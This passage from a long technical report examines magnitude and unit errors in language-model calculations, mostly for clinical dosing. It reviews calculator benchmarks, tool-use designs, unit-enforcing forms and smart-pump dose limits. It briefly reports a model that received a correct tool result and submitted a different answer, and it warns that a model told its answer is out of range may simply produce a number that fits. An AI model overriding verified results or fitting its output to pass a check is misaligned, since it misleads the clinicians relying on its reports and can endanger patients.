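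The error bands give only an upper limit on the rate of magnitude errors. GLM-5 answered all 420 questions and was off by 50% or more on 9.8% of them, so at most 9.8% of its answers had magnitude errors. GPT-5.2's figure was 9.3%, but that includes missing answers, and 5% of its attempts produced no usable answer.

A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, also graded the working on eight points, including consistent units and physical plausibility. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.79 out of 2 for plausibility, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.04. The grader agreed least with a human expert on plausibility, and was more lenient than the expert.

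*THERMOQA* (Düzkar, 2026) tested six models on 293 questions about steam, refrigerants and engines, and asked for each answer in the form "symbol = value unit". Scores ranged from 73.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 94.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. An answer passed if it was within 2% of the right value or within 0.5 of it. Düzkar found that the 0.5 margin let through errors of more than 20% in efficiencies and other dimensionless numbers between 0 and 1, and used a tighter margin for those quantities.

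The same flaw seems to remain for small quantities with units. A kilogram of liquid water takes up about 0.001 cubic metres. An answer of 0.1 cubic metres is a hundred times too large, but it passes the rule as written because it is within the fixed margin of 0.5. A tester who copies this kind of rule should use the log error instead of the fixed margin.

Düzkar also reports that the models often multiplied by a compressor's efficiency to find the work it needs, when they should have divided by it. For a compressor that is 80% efficient, this makes the answer 36% too low. A unit check would not catch the mistake, because efficiency has no units.

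*Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) has the harshest marking. Its benchmark has 696 problems for models that can read diagrams, and a grading model scores each solution in eight stages, starting from 10 points per stage. Solutions lose 4 points for a unit conversion error and all 10 for a dimensional inconsistency. A physically impossible result, such as a temperature below absolute zero, also multiplies the final score by 0.9. But any error above 10% in the final number gets the same penalty, however large it is.

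Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.87 out of 10 under this system, and the small model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.67. The same grader gave Gemini's solutions 8.0 when it marked them in a single pass. Wasiq and colleagues attribute the gap to leniency in the single pass. Nine engineering students agreed closely with the stricter scores, but they could see those scores while rating, which probably pulled their ratings closer. An engineering firm that uses one model to check another's calculation should at least make checking the units a separate task.

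None of the three benchmarks reports how many answers were wrong by a factor of ten, but an older one, *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), counts unit errors. It gave models 520 graduate questions on the physics of solids and liquids, then used GPT-4o to classify the mistakes of 17 of the models. Unit or dimensional errors made up 49 of the 6,476 labelled errors (0.8%), with between 0 and 6 per model out of roughly 300 to 460. Misused concepts made up 58% and mathematical or logical mistakes 26%.

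These counts fit the EngTrace result, in which experts blamed units in one reading out of 411, but they don't show what share of mistakes a dimension check would catch. An algebra slip that turns L³ into L² would count as a mathematical mistake, and a decimal slip probably would too, but the check would catch only the algebra slip.

One of the problems is to find the lifetime of a particle that decays into two lighter ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly, then checked its units. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 32π instead of 8π in the formula, which made the lifetime four times too long. The same unit check would not have caught their error.

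## Giving arithmetic and unit conversion to software tools

One defence is to let the model read the text and leave the arithmetic to ordinary software, which does not drop a zero when it multiplies. This removes most arithmetic mistakes, but the program can only use the numbers that the model gives it. If the model passes on a patient's weight as 3,200 kg instead of 3,200 g, the program will do a correct calculation with a weight that is 1,000 times too high.

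### Who does what

Take the newborn's infusion again, with the weight written in the notes as 3,200 g. The order is for 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, from a syringe that contains 1.6 mg per millilitre. If software does as much of the work as possible, the steps are:

1. The model reads the order and identifies the calculation, here a pump rate.
2. It finds the values and copies each one with its unit.
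3. It sends them to the software in a tool call, which is a request to an outside program.
4. The software looks up the formula and converts the inputs to the units that the formula needs, so 3,200 g becomes 3.2 kg.
5. The software calculates the rate, 0.6 mL/h.
6. The screen shows that result exactly as the software returned it.

Many systems described as "using tools" leave some of the arithmetic or unit conversion to the model. In all of the designs below, the model still has to find the values and their units.

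| Design | Source of the formula | Who converts units | Who calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in the prompt | Reference text | Model | Model |
| Model writes a program for each case | Model's memory | Model, inside the program | Software |
| Formula in the prompt, and model writes a program | Reference text | Model, inside the program | Software |
| Model writes one program per formula in advance | Reference text | Stored program | Software |
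| People write a library of calculators | Library | Library | Software |

When the model writes a program for each case, it also writes the unit conversion and can get it wrong. For the newborn, the conversion might be the line "weight = 3200 / 1000". If the model leaves out the division, the program runs without an error message and returns 600 mL/h.

The same thing happens when the model relabels a blood result, as in the earlier creatinine example. Doctors often estimate how well a man's kidneys clear creatinine with this formula, which needs his weight in kilograms and his creatinine in milligrams per decilitre:

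clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

A 60-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine of 134 micromoles per litre (1.52 mg/dL) has a clearance of about 53 mL per minute. If the model enters 134 without converting it to mg/dL, the program returns 0.6, which would mean his kidneys had almost stopped working. The program can't detect the error because it receives the number without its unit. Running it again with the same input gives the same answer.

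### What code fixes and what the formula fixes

Wang and colleagues, who regraded MedCalc-Bench step by step, also built MedRaC, a system that gives a model two aids. MedRaC finds the relevant formula in a collection taken from MDCalc and adds it to the prompt, and it has the model write Python code instead of doing the arithmetic itself. They tested each aid separately on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, using the 940 questions left after removing faulty ones. Another model then labelled the mistakes, and one answer could have several.

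| Type of error | Neither aid | Code only | Formula only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Wrong or distorted formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Missing value | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |
| Adjustment for sex, race or similar | 148 | 93 | 44 | 43 |
| Clinical finding misread | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |
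| Rounding | 11 | 17 | 35 | 22 |

Code alone cut arithmetic errors by 79% but unit errors by only 11%. The formula removed about four times as many unit errors as code did, with 97 against 23 when each was used alone and 98 against 24 when each was added to the other. This is probably because a published formula usually states the units of its inputs, such as milligrams per decilitre for creatinine.

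Putting one worked example for the same calculator in the prompt was simpler and did equally well on units. With the example but without code or retrieval, the model made 82 unit errors. It also made 455 arithmetic errors, so the example could not replace code.

Using code alone was also associated with more wrong and missing values, for unclear reasons. The counts are rough because the labelling model agreed with medical experts about arithmetic errors only 74% of the time. They also don't show how large the errors were.

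Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy, which was 64.7% with both code and the formula, 53.1% without code, and 25.6% without the formula. These figures match GPT-4o mini's results elsewhere in the paper, not Llama's, so they suggest that the formula matters more than code for a second model too. The measured effect of code on arithmetic errors depended on which model graded the answers. Without code, one grader classified the first mistake as arithmetic in 32% of failed answers, and another did so in 7%. With code, the figure was between 1% and 3% for all three graders.

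Finding the right formula was comparatively easy. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the collection from 55 formulas to 785, the correct one was always among the top two search results.

### Programs written case by case

Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, tested program writing more directly. They gave each model the formula and the correct input values, then asked it either to do the arithmetic itself or to write a program. Writing a program raised the score of Qwen2.5 32B from 83.5% to 90.5%. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 72.0% to 75.3%, a gain that could be due to chance. Mistral 7B's score fell from 39.1% to 31.4%, and almost a third of its attempts produced no usable answer.

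The researchers then read a sample of 60 wrong answers from each Qwen model. Wrong variables or units accounted for 46 of the smaller model's errors and 32 of the larger one's, even though the prompt had supplied the right values. Some of the programs converted values that needed no conversion. A model can therefore make a unit error after finding the right number, and writing a program adds another step where this can happen.

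A library written by people did much better on the cases it covered. It contained 22 calculators, enough for 440 of the 1,100 questions, and it was right on all 440 when it received the correct values. When Qwen2.5 32B had to find the values in the patient's note, the library gave the right answer 97.5% of the time, a wrong answer 0.5% of the time, and no answer the other 2%. When the model did the arithmetic itself on the same 440 questions, it was wrong 8.6% of the time, although it was given the formula and the values.

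But the library could not answer the other 660 questions. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend using a checked library where one exists, having the model write a program where one doesn't, and giving no answer where neither is reliable. For drug doses, a hospital could reasonably skip model-written programs, since it can write calculators for the drugs it stocks.

Developers can also train a model to write these programs. In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) raised Llama 3 8B's score from 27.1% to 54.4% this way, while training it to answer directly raised the score only to 33.4%. They note that a script with a wrong conversion factor may differ from the correct one by a single constant. Extra training that concentrated on such near-identical pairs added about one percentage point.

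A wrong input can be hard to see in good code, as an example in their paper shows. The note describes a 73-year-old white man, but the script beside it uses an age of 49 and the adjustment for a Black patient. The script's formula is correct. Running it gives a kidney function of 6.3, but the paper prints 49.7. This mismatch suggests that someone pasted in another patient's script.

### Writing each calculator once

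A model can also write the calculators in advance. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 look up the rules for each of MedCalc-Bench's 55 calculators and write a Python function for it. They tested each function on eight cases with known answers and let GPT-5.5 repair it up to four times. The much smaller Qwen3 8B then read each patient's note and filled in a form, entering each measurement as a value and a unit, and the stored function did any unit conversion and the arithmetic.

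This system got 86.7% of the answers right, compared with 69.5% when the same small model gave the answer itself. Without the form's definitions and the worked examples, the system scored 79.2%. Each case took about 2.6 seconds on two graphics cards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.2% in Anthropic's own test by writing fresh Python each time, so a strong model may not need stored functions for accuracy. But a pharmacist can inspect and test a stored function before anyone relies on it.

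The stored functions do need testing, because even with the correct inputs they gave the right answer only 94.9% of the time. When GPT-5.5 wrote them without looking up the rules or making repairs, they were right 74.5% of the time. Of the system's 146 wrong answers, Zhong and colleagues trace 80 to values the small model misread and 66 to the functions.

One of those functions converts between steroids. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", and because the longer name contains the shorter one, it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone. The small model had copied the drug and dose correctly, but the function returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg, which is 19% too low. The same kind of mistake in a list of units, such as searching for "g" before "mg", could cause a far larger error. A bug in a stored function affects every patient whose order uses that line, though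 a single fix corrects it for all of them.

### When the model can skip the tool

In these systems the designers decided when software would calculate. Many products leave that decision to the model.

*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models that had access to a database of patient records, web search and a Python interpreter. The 118 tasks used vague requests like those a doctor might make, such as asking how much danger a patient is in without naming a score. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 33.9% of its calculations right. Before calculating, it chose about two thirds of the calculators correctly and found 71% of the data, so arithmetic was only part of the problem.

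Most of the models rarely used Python. GPT-5 ran it about once in 17 tasks, though Claude Opus 4.5 ran it about four times per task. Frequent use did not guarantee accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 3.4 runs per task but got 1% of its calculations right. Zhu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to plan the work, look up each calculator and compute in Python. Its use of Python rose from 0.13 to 7.3 runs per task, and its accuracy rose from 3.1% to 15.0%.

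A model may also call a tool and then discard the result. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran MedCalc-Bench with and without a calculator and a restricted Python interpreter. Tools helped some models a great deal, made little difference to others and lowered the scores of several. The researchers sorted the cases in which a model did worse with tools:

| Model | Cases that got worse | Made no tool call | Used a tool, still wrong | Changed a correct result | Unreadable answer |
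|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44 | 2% | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54 | 44% | 35% | 7% | 0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 219 | 24% | 25% | 0% | 47% |
| Granite 4.0H Small | 295 | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages leave out some smaller categories. Some of the cases without a tool call are probably due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Chance is a weaker excuse for the 13 cases in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview received the correct answer from the tool and submitted a different one. These cases make up about 1% of the benchmark's questions, but a hospital that tested only the calculator would miss them.

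Both studies predate the strongest current models, which may call tools more reliably. A designer can avoid relying on the model to call the tool by making the call compulsory and having the program copy the result straight to the screen. If the model's own answer differs, it can add a warning beside the result. This design prevents the model from overruling a faulty calculator. The table from Warner and colleagues can't show how often a model would be right to do so, because it lists only cases that got worse.

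### Errors in the calculators themselves

Calculators written by people can also contain errors. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, the audit from March 2026, checked the benchmark's 55 calculators against published sources and found more than 20 errors, nine of them in formulas or logic. Besides the insulin and fentanyl errors described earlier, one calculator swapped two digits in the molecular weight of bilirubin, using 548.66 instead of 584.66. Another misspelt "liver disease" in its code, so it never added the points for liver disease to a patient's score. Neither mistake would stop the program or produce an error message.

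Other researchers found further faults in the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues removed every question for one heart-rhythm calculator because the question asked for seconds and the answer key was in milliseconds, so a correct answer looked a thousand times too small. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues checked the 55 formula descriptions they had been giving their models, found that 28 were wrong or incomplete, corrected them and reran their tests. Hospitals should expect similar faults in their own libraries until someone has worked through each calculator by hand.

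The audit also tested models with the formula available. When the prompt included the calculator's specification, GLM-4.6V's score rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on all 1,100 questions, and GLM-4.7's rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on 275 of them. Both models could run Python with or without the specification, so access to code does not explain the gain. The audit concludes that the benchmark mainly tests exact arithmetic and memory for formulas. Clinicians look up formulas, so the higher scores are more relevant to hospital use.

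With formula lookup and the best version of the prompt, GLM-4.6V still gave 198 wrong answers. GPT-5.2, using search and other tools, solved 140 of these problems. According to the audit, 29 of the remaining 58 errors came from the model, 19 came from the answer key or the marking, and ten were ambiguous. In four of the 19, the note and the answer key used conflicting units.

### A form that refuses a bare number

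The audit's prompt told the model to give a value and a unit for every input, but in a sample reply printed in the audit, the model gave a height of 1.57 and a weight of 49.0 without units. Zhong and colleagues also asked for a value and a unit, but their instructions for writing the calculators allowed plain numbers too. A model may not follow an instruction in its prompt, so the software has to enforce the unit requirement.

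For the newborn's infusion, the software could require three entries for each input. The third is the basis, meaning what the amount applies to.

| Input | Value | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3,200 | g | Current body weight |
| Dose rate | 5 | micrograms | Per kilogram per minute |
| Strength | 1.6 | mg | Per millilitre |

The program then follows fixed rules:

1. If any entry is missing, reject the request. Never fill in a usual unit or reuse one from an earlier order.
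2. Accept only the units listed for that input. A weight can be in grams, kilograms or pounds.
3. Use the basis to choose the formula. "Per kilogram per minute" means multiplying by the weight, and "per minute" means leaving the weight out.
4. Convert with stored factors and calculate.
5. Return the result with its unit and basis, along with the inputs used, and show it without letting the model retype it.

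None of the studies above tested this exact form, but its effect on particular mistakes is easy to work out. The correct answer is 0.6 mL/h.

| What the model sends | What the program does | Pump rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 3,200 g | Converts it to 3.2 kg | 0.6 mL/h |
| Weight 3,200, no unit | Rejects it | None |
| Weight 3.2 mL | Rejects it | None |
| Dose 5 micrograms, no basis | Rejects it | None |
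| Weight 3,200 kg | Accepts it | 600 mL/h |
| Dose 5 mg per kilogram per minute | Accepts it | 600 mL/h |
| Dose 50 micrograms per kilogram per minute | Accepts it | 6 mL/h |
| Dose 5 micrograms per minute | Accepts it | 0.19 mL/h |

The form rejects entries with missing information or impossible units, and the model no longer does the conversion. However, the form still accepts any entry that is complete but wrong, including decimal slips and unit relabelling, which are the errors most often off by an exact power of ten.

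Requiring a unit also creates a risk, because a model that can't find the unit may guess one to get the request accepted. The form therefore needs an "unknown" option that sends the question to a person. In the San Francisco case, this form would have made the doctor choose between milligrams and milligrams per kilogram, but the doctor could still have chosen the wrong one.

A fourth entry on the newborn's form, for the exact words from the note, would catch some of the errors that get through. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a clinical calculator that requires the model to supply evidence from the note for each value and sends inconsistent inputs back for the model to extract again. With the exact words, the program could compare "3,200 g" with the 3,200 kg in the weight field and reject the request. It could catch the 50 micrograms in the same way. The check would not help if the note itself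 were wrong, as when a nurse has written 32 kg for a baby who weighs 3.2 kg.

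## Setting limits on plausible values

A form that requires a value, a unit and a basis will still accept 50 micrograms instead of 5, or a newborn's weight of 3,200 kg. A range limit, which flags or blocks values outside set bounds, can catch both errors even when the correct value is unknown. Users can override a soft limit but not a hard one.

Hospitals have used such limits for more than 20 years on smart pumps, which compare each programmed dose with a stored list of drugs and limits called a drug library. APSF (2003), a newsletter on safety in anaesthesia, called this check a "test of reasonableness". In one of its examples, a doctor ordered nitroglycerin in micrograms per minute, but someone programmed it in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the patient got 60 times the intended dose.

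### How far apart the right doses are

A limit works only if wrong values fall outside the range where correct values usually lie. Whether a tenfold dose error falls outside that range depends on how widely correct doses vary. Doses are easier to compare on a base-10 log scale, where a tenfold error always moves a dose by 1.

Suppose the lowest usual dose of a drug is L and the highest is H. An upper limit has to be above H, or it would flag correct doses. To catch every tenfold overdose it also has to be below 10L, the smallest dose that such an error can produce:

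H < upper limit < 10L

An upper limit should allow every usual dose and catch every tenfold overdose. If usual doses run from 1 to 2 mg/kg, any limit between 2 and 10 mg/kg does both. If they run from 1 to 30 mg/kg, no limit can, because one high enough to allow 30 mg/kg would miss a 1 mg/kg dose mistakenly written as 10. Opioid doses can vary this widely because patients who have taken opioids for months tolerate doses that could kill a new patient. A limit shared by both groups may therefore miss a tenfold overdose in new patients, for whom it is most dangerous.

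Real doses have no sharp minimum or maximum, so the next table assumes that their logarithms follow a normal distribution and that the stated range, L to H, covers the middle 95% of correct doses. The standard deviation of the logarithms is then log₁₀(H ÷ L) ÷ 3.92. The upper limit in each row is set to flag one correct dose in 1,000.

| Highest usual dose ÷ lowest | Standard deviation of the log dose | Tenfold error, in standard deviations | Tenfold overdoses caught |
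|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 13.0 | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 5.6 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 30 | 0.38 | 2.7 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 13% |

### Choosing the reference population

When plausible doses vary widely, the usual remedy is to compare each dose with those for similar patients. Howlett, Butler and colleagues (2020) note in *The Impact of Technology on Prescribing Errors in Pediatric Intensive Care* that patients in such units weigh from under 1 kg to over 100 kg. Weight alone therefore makes the total dose vary a hundredfold, as in the last row of the table. A limit in milligrams per kilogram removes most of that variation. For example, 1,200 mg of paracetamol is 150 mg/kg for the 8 kg infant but 15 mg/kg for an 80 kg adult.

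Engineers can also set limits on ratios. The cantilever in the earlier example bends by about a thousandth of its length. A limit on that fraction would suit long and short beams better than a limit in millimetres.

The right limit also depends on the drug, the route, the patient's age and the reason for treatment. *Sensitivity and specificity of dosing alerts for dosing errors* (Stultz, Porter and Nahata, 2014) found that a children's hospital's alert system missed errors most often because it had no separate dose range for the condition being treated. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* describes a study in which using laboratory results and a few other details to decide when to warn raised the share of alerts that flagged real problems from 12.2% to 23.3%. Opioids need separate limits for new and tolerant patients. But each further division leaves fewer past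 doses for setting each limit, and more limits to keep up to date.

A dose limit per kilogram can't detect a wrong weight. For the newborn recorded as weighing 3,200 kg, the ordered dose of 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute is normal, but the pump would run at 600 mL/h. The software therefore also needs a limit on weight for the patient's age.

Software can learn these ranges from past prescriptions. Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, trained a separate program for each of 21 oral drugs, using the ages, weights and daily doses in six years of records from a Japanese hospital. The programs flagged 27 of 31 real errors that pharmacists had caught. This approach avoids writing a rule where the drug's label gives no dose for children, but it needs a long record, and the study included only drugs with more than 1,000 prescriptions.

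### Limits tested on newborns' pumps

In the Helsinki study, *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, researchers set soft upper limits for four drugs before their newborn unit began using the limits. They multiplied the highest usual dose by 1.1, which leaves doctors room to round. For fentanyl, the highest usual dose was 2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, so the limit was 2.2. They then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg.

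| What the researchers programmed | Tests | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | 32 | 0 |
| Twice the usual dose | 32 | 12 |
| Five times | 32 | 26 |
| Ten times | 32 | 32 |
| Another drug's rate | 98 | 24 |

The perfect score for tenfold errors follows from the rule above, since every limit was less than ten times the lowest dose tested. Dopamine came closest to failing, with a limit of 16.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, about eight times the lowest usual dose of 2. Five times that dose is 10, which is a normal dose for another baby, so the pump gave no warning.

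One of the unit's error reports shows a gap in these tests. A doctor prescribed noradrenaline at 0.03 mL/h, and someone programmed 0.3. At the strength used in the tests, the limit for a 1 kg baby was 0.82 mL/h, so the pump would have accepted the tenfold overdose. The prescribed rate was below the usual range, and multiplying it by ten brought it within that range. The tests could not reveal this because they started only from usual doses.

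### How many alarms are real

Magnitude errors are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber them even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a model produces 10,000 doses, of which 5 are wrong, and a hospital must choose between two limits. The narrower limit catches 90% of the errors and flags 2% of the correct doses. The wider one catches 80% of the errors and flags 0.1% of the correct doses.

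| | Narrower limit | Wider limit |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, on average | 4.5 | 4 |
| Errors missed, on average | 0.5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 200 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are real | 2% | 29% |

Over 20,000 doses, the narrower limit catches one more error than the wider one and raises about 380 more false alarms. At two minutes each, those alarms take almost 13 hours of staff time. Staff may also read the 200th warning less carefully than the tenth. If the added alarms make them even one ninth less likely to act on a real warning, the narrower limit stops no more errors than the wider one.

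When a model is more accurate, each flag is less likely to mark a real error. If the model makes one error in 10,000 instead of five, the wider limit still raises ten false alarms, and the share of flags that mark real errors falls from 29% to 7%.

Hospital figures look more like those for the narrower limit. Stultz and colleagues examined 47,181 orders from one month and found 257 dosing errors of all sizes. The alert system caught 60.3% of the errors, or about 155, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the correct orders, or about 1,780, so only 8.0% of its alerts were for actual errors.

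Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. In one test by Nagata and colleagues, 98.6% of the flagged prescriptions were overdoses, but half the prescriptions in that test were artificial errors. Their results imply that the programs wrongly flagged about 1.4% of normal prescriptions. At that rate, if five in 10,000 prescriptions were overdoses, roughly 3% of the flagged prescriptions would be overdoses.

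Fewer false alarms are possible. Nagata and colleagues cite a hospital trial of MedAware, a commercial system that also learns from past records. The system flagged 282 of 78,017 prescriptions, or 0.4%, and staff stopped or changed 135 of those. These counts don't measure how many errors it missed.

### Soft limits and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing too many useless ones, as the doctor did in the San Francisco overdose. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, studied more than 370,000 infusion starts over three years in a newborn unit in Cincinnati. Nurses overrode 79% of the warnings that a dose exceeded the soft maximum. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, found a higher override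 rate, 92.9%, across 90 institutions, using data from 2014 to 2020. The researchers work for Baxter, a pump maker, but the figure does not make its products look good.

If only 8% of alerts flag real errors, a perfect user would override 92% of them, so a high override rate doesn't prove that staff are careless. Staff need to pick out the real ones, but Stultz and colleagues report that prescribers overrode the alerts on the dosing errors too, though the count may exclude doses that prescribers corrected immediately. About 41% of the errors with alerts reached the patient, so later checks presumably stopped the rest.

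Most overrides do no harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review, describes a study of dose alerts in which patients suffered harm from a drug after 1.3 of every 100 appropriate overrides and 5.0 of every 100 inappropriate ones.

False alarms also cluster around particular patients. In one month in Cincinnati, a single patient accounted for 75% of all pump alerts, including all 415 for the opioid hydromorphone. Such clusters mostly came from patients near the end of life whose doses of opioids and sedatives had risen far above normal. A nurse caring for the Cincinnati patient would have struggled to spot a real tenfold error among the warnings. Melton and colleagues point out that the limits on current pumps cannot be adjusted for one person.

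A more demanding override could catch some errors. In the children's prescribing software described in *Using a computerized provider order entry system*, a doctor who wants an unusual dose has to retype the exact number. The designers preferred retyping to asking for a reason, because a doctor can have a good reason for a high dose and still mistype it.

### What hard limits stop and what they cost

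Hard limits change behaviour much more than warnings do. In a children's intensive care unit, Balasuriya, Vyles and colleagues (2017), in *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts*, found that doctors submitted 65.7% of orders unchanged after a soft alert but only 7.4% after a hard one. (Some route around the hard alerts evidently existed.)

The Cincinnati pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some by as much as 29 times. Melton and colleagues looked at 20 of them and judged 15 to be real errors, including misplaced decimal points. In the other five, nurses had probably set a high rate on purpose to fill the tubing quickly. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts in Bogotá to give noradrenaline at up to 280 micrograms per kilogram per minute. That is 350 times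 the hard limit of 0.8, and no patient should ever need such a dose.

Limits don't catch a wrong dose that falls within the normal range, so counts of blocked doses don't show how many errors remain. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a survey of one hospital that found 37 wrong infusion rates and 14 wrong drugs. The researchers estimated that smart pumps working on their own would have prevented only one of these errors.

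*A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety* (2005) compared alternate eight-week periods with the pumps' warnings on and off, covering 744 admissions. It found no clear fall in serious errors, and nurses often bypassed the drug library or ignored its warnings. AHRQ PSNet's *Standard drug concentrations and smart-pump technology* (2011) summarises a study that reported 73% fewer infusion errors, but the hospital had made three changes together, so the pumps' share of the improvement is unknown.

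Bypassing the library removes the hard limits as well as the soft ones. Nurses in Cincinnati ran 13% of infusions this way, partly because the library lacked some of the fluids they used. In Bogotá the figure was 34%. Grissinger (2015), in *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology*, describes a pharmacist who typed a patient's weight of 74 kg into the dose field for heparin, a blood thinner, so the order became 74 units per kilogram per hour instead of 13. The pharmacist overrode a warning. When the nurse tried to load the order automatically, the pump raised an alert, so she programmed the pump by hand. The patient received 5,476 units in an hour instead of 962.

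A hard limit can also block the right treatment. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians to either a nearly hard stop or the usual phone call from a pharmacist. The stop blocked orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the stops, compared with 13.5% of the equivalent orders in the other group.

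The ethics board at first questioned whether it was fair to deny the stop to half the clinicians. It later ended the trial early because, in the group with the stop, three patients waited one to three days for a drug they needed and a fourth, who was critically ill, never got a preventive antibiotic. The records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The stop applied to a combination of drugs, not the size of a dose, but a dose limit set too low would delay treatment in the same way.

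Hard limits should therefore be set above any dose a specialist would defend, and staff should have a fast way to reach someone who can approve an exception. The Helsinki researchers used only soft limits because intensive care patients sometimes need doses above the usual maximum.

### Lower bounds

An upper limit can't catch a dose that is ten times too low. Underdoses made up almost 30% of the tenfold errors in Toronto and 11 of the 31 real errors that Nagata and colleagues collected.

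Doses that are too low are harder to catch. The Japanese programs caught 96% of artificial overdoses at twice the maximum, but only 79% of underdoses at a tenth of the minimum, and 18% for one antibiotic. They also missed a real order of 0.25 mg of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, for a 13-year-old whose minimum dose was about 50 times higher. One likely reason is that the programs compared the doses themselves rather than their logarithms. On a linear scale, 0.25 mg and 12 mg are close together if other patients take 100 mg.

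Lower limits also add alarms. In Cincinnati, a third of all warnings were about low doses, and Melton and colleagues thought these warnings had little potential to prevent harm. That is reasonable for a sedative that nurses adjust all day, but less so for an antibiotic or a seizure drug, because a tenth of the intended dose may leave the patient untreated. A hospital can set lower limits only for drugs where an underdose could do such harm.

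An input value that is too low can cause an overdose. If the model reads the strength of the newborn's syringe as 0.16 mg/mL instead of 1.6, the software calculates a pump rate ten times too high. Inputs that the formula divides by therefore need a lower limit, even when only overdoses are a concern.

### Limits for a model's answers

The newborn's infusion is again the example, with figures that are illustrative and not for treatment. Suppose usual doses run from 2 to 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute and specialists occasionally go up to 15. A soft range of 1.8 to 11 allows for rounding. A hard maximum of 18 is above any defensible dose and below 20, which is ten times the lowest usual dose. The unit accepts weights from 0.4 to 6 kg and stocks the drug in one strength. The baby weighs 3.2 kg and the right dose is 5.

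| What the model enters | Value that the software checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 3,200 kg | 3,200 kg | Block |
| Dose 5 mg per kilogram per minute | 5,000 micrograms/kg/min | Block |
| Dose 50 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 50 micrograms/kg/min | Block |
| Strength 0.16 mg/mL | Not in stock | Block |
| Dose 5 micrograms per minute | 1.6 micrograms/kg/min | Warn |
| Dose 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 0.5 micrograms/kg/min | Warn |
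| Dose 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 10 micrograms/kg/min | Accept |

The last entry is twice the right dose but passes the limit check. To catch it, the software would have to compare the entry with the doctor's order. *Smart Pump Interoperability in a Pediatric Hospital* (VanHorn, 2024) makes the same point about pumps, where a nurse can mistype a dose and stay within the limits. If the order goes straight to the pump, the nurse doesn't have to type the dose.

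Pharmacists and the ward's clinicians should set the limits, starting from a published dosing guide and comparing it with several years of past doses. Where the two disagree, the guide may omit an accepted use of the drug, or the records may contain old errors. Someone must then be responsible for maintaining the limits. The Cincinnati team reviewed its library every month and updated it four or five times a year, yet the same half-dozen or so drugs caused the most alerts throughout. For morphine, many warnings concerned doses only 20% above the soft limit, which suggests the limit was too low.

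When an answer breaks a soft limit, the software should hold it until a person has seen the value, the usual range and the passage in the notes that the model used. A warning in a log file won't stop a dose that has already gone to the pump. A pharmacist should have to approve any answer that breaks a hard limit. Patients with a known tolerance can have their own limits, with an expiry date.

A model told that its answer is out of range may simply produce a number that fits. If the error came from a misread weight, the new dose will look normal but still be wrong, and nobody will know that the first answer failed.

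Like the unit requirement, the limits have to be enforced by software separate from the model, because a reassuring comment in the notes might lead a model to drop an objection. A model that has misread grams as kilograms may also use the same wrong weight to check its own answer. For the same reason, the age and weight that select the limit should come from the patient's record, not from the model. The software must check the final number the system outputs, after all conversions.

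Before switching the limits on, the hospital can repeat the Helsinki test by multiplying the lowest and highest doses of each drug by ten and by a tenth. It should include the unusually low doses that the Helsinki tests left out. It can then run the limits on past doses that a pharmacist has confirmed as correct. If about 3,000 of these doses produce no flags, the hospital can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below one in 1,000 (by the rule of three, 3/n).

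## Catching wrong scales in financial figures

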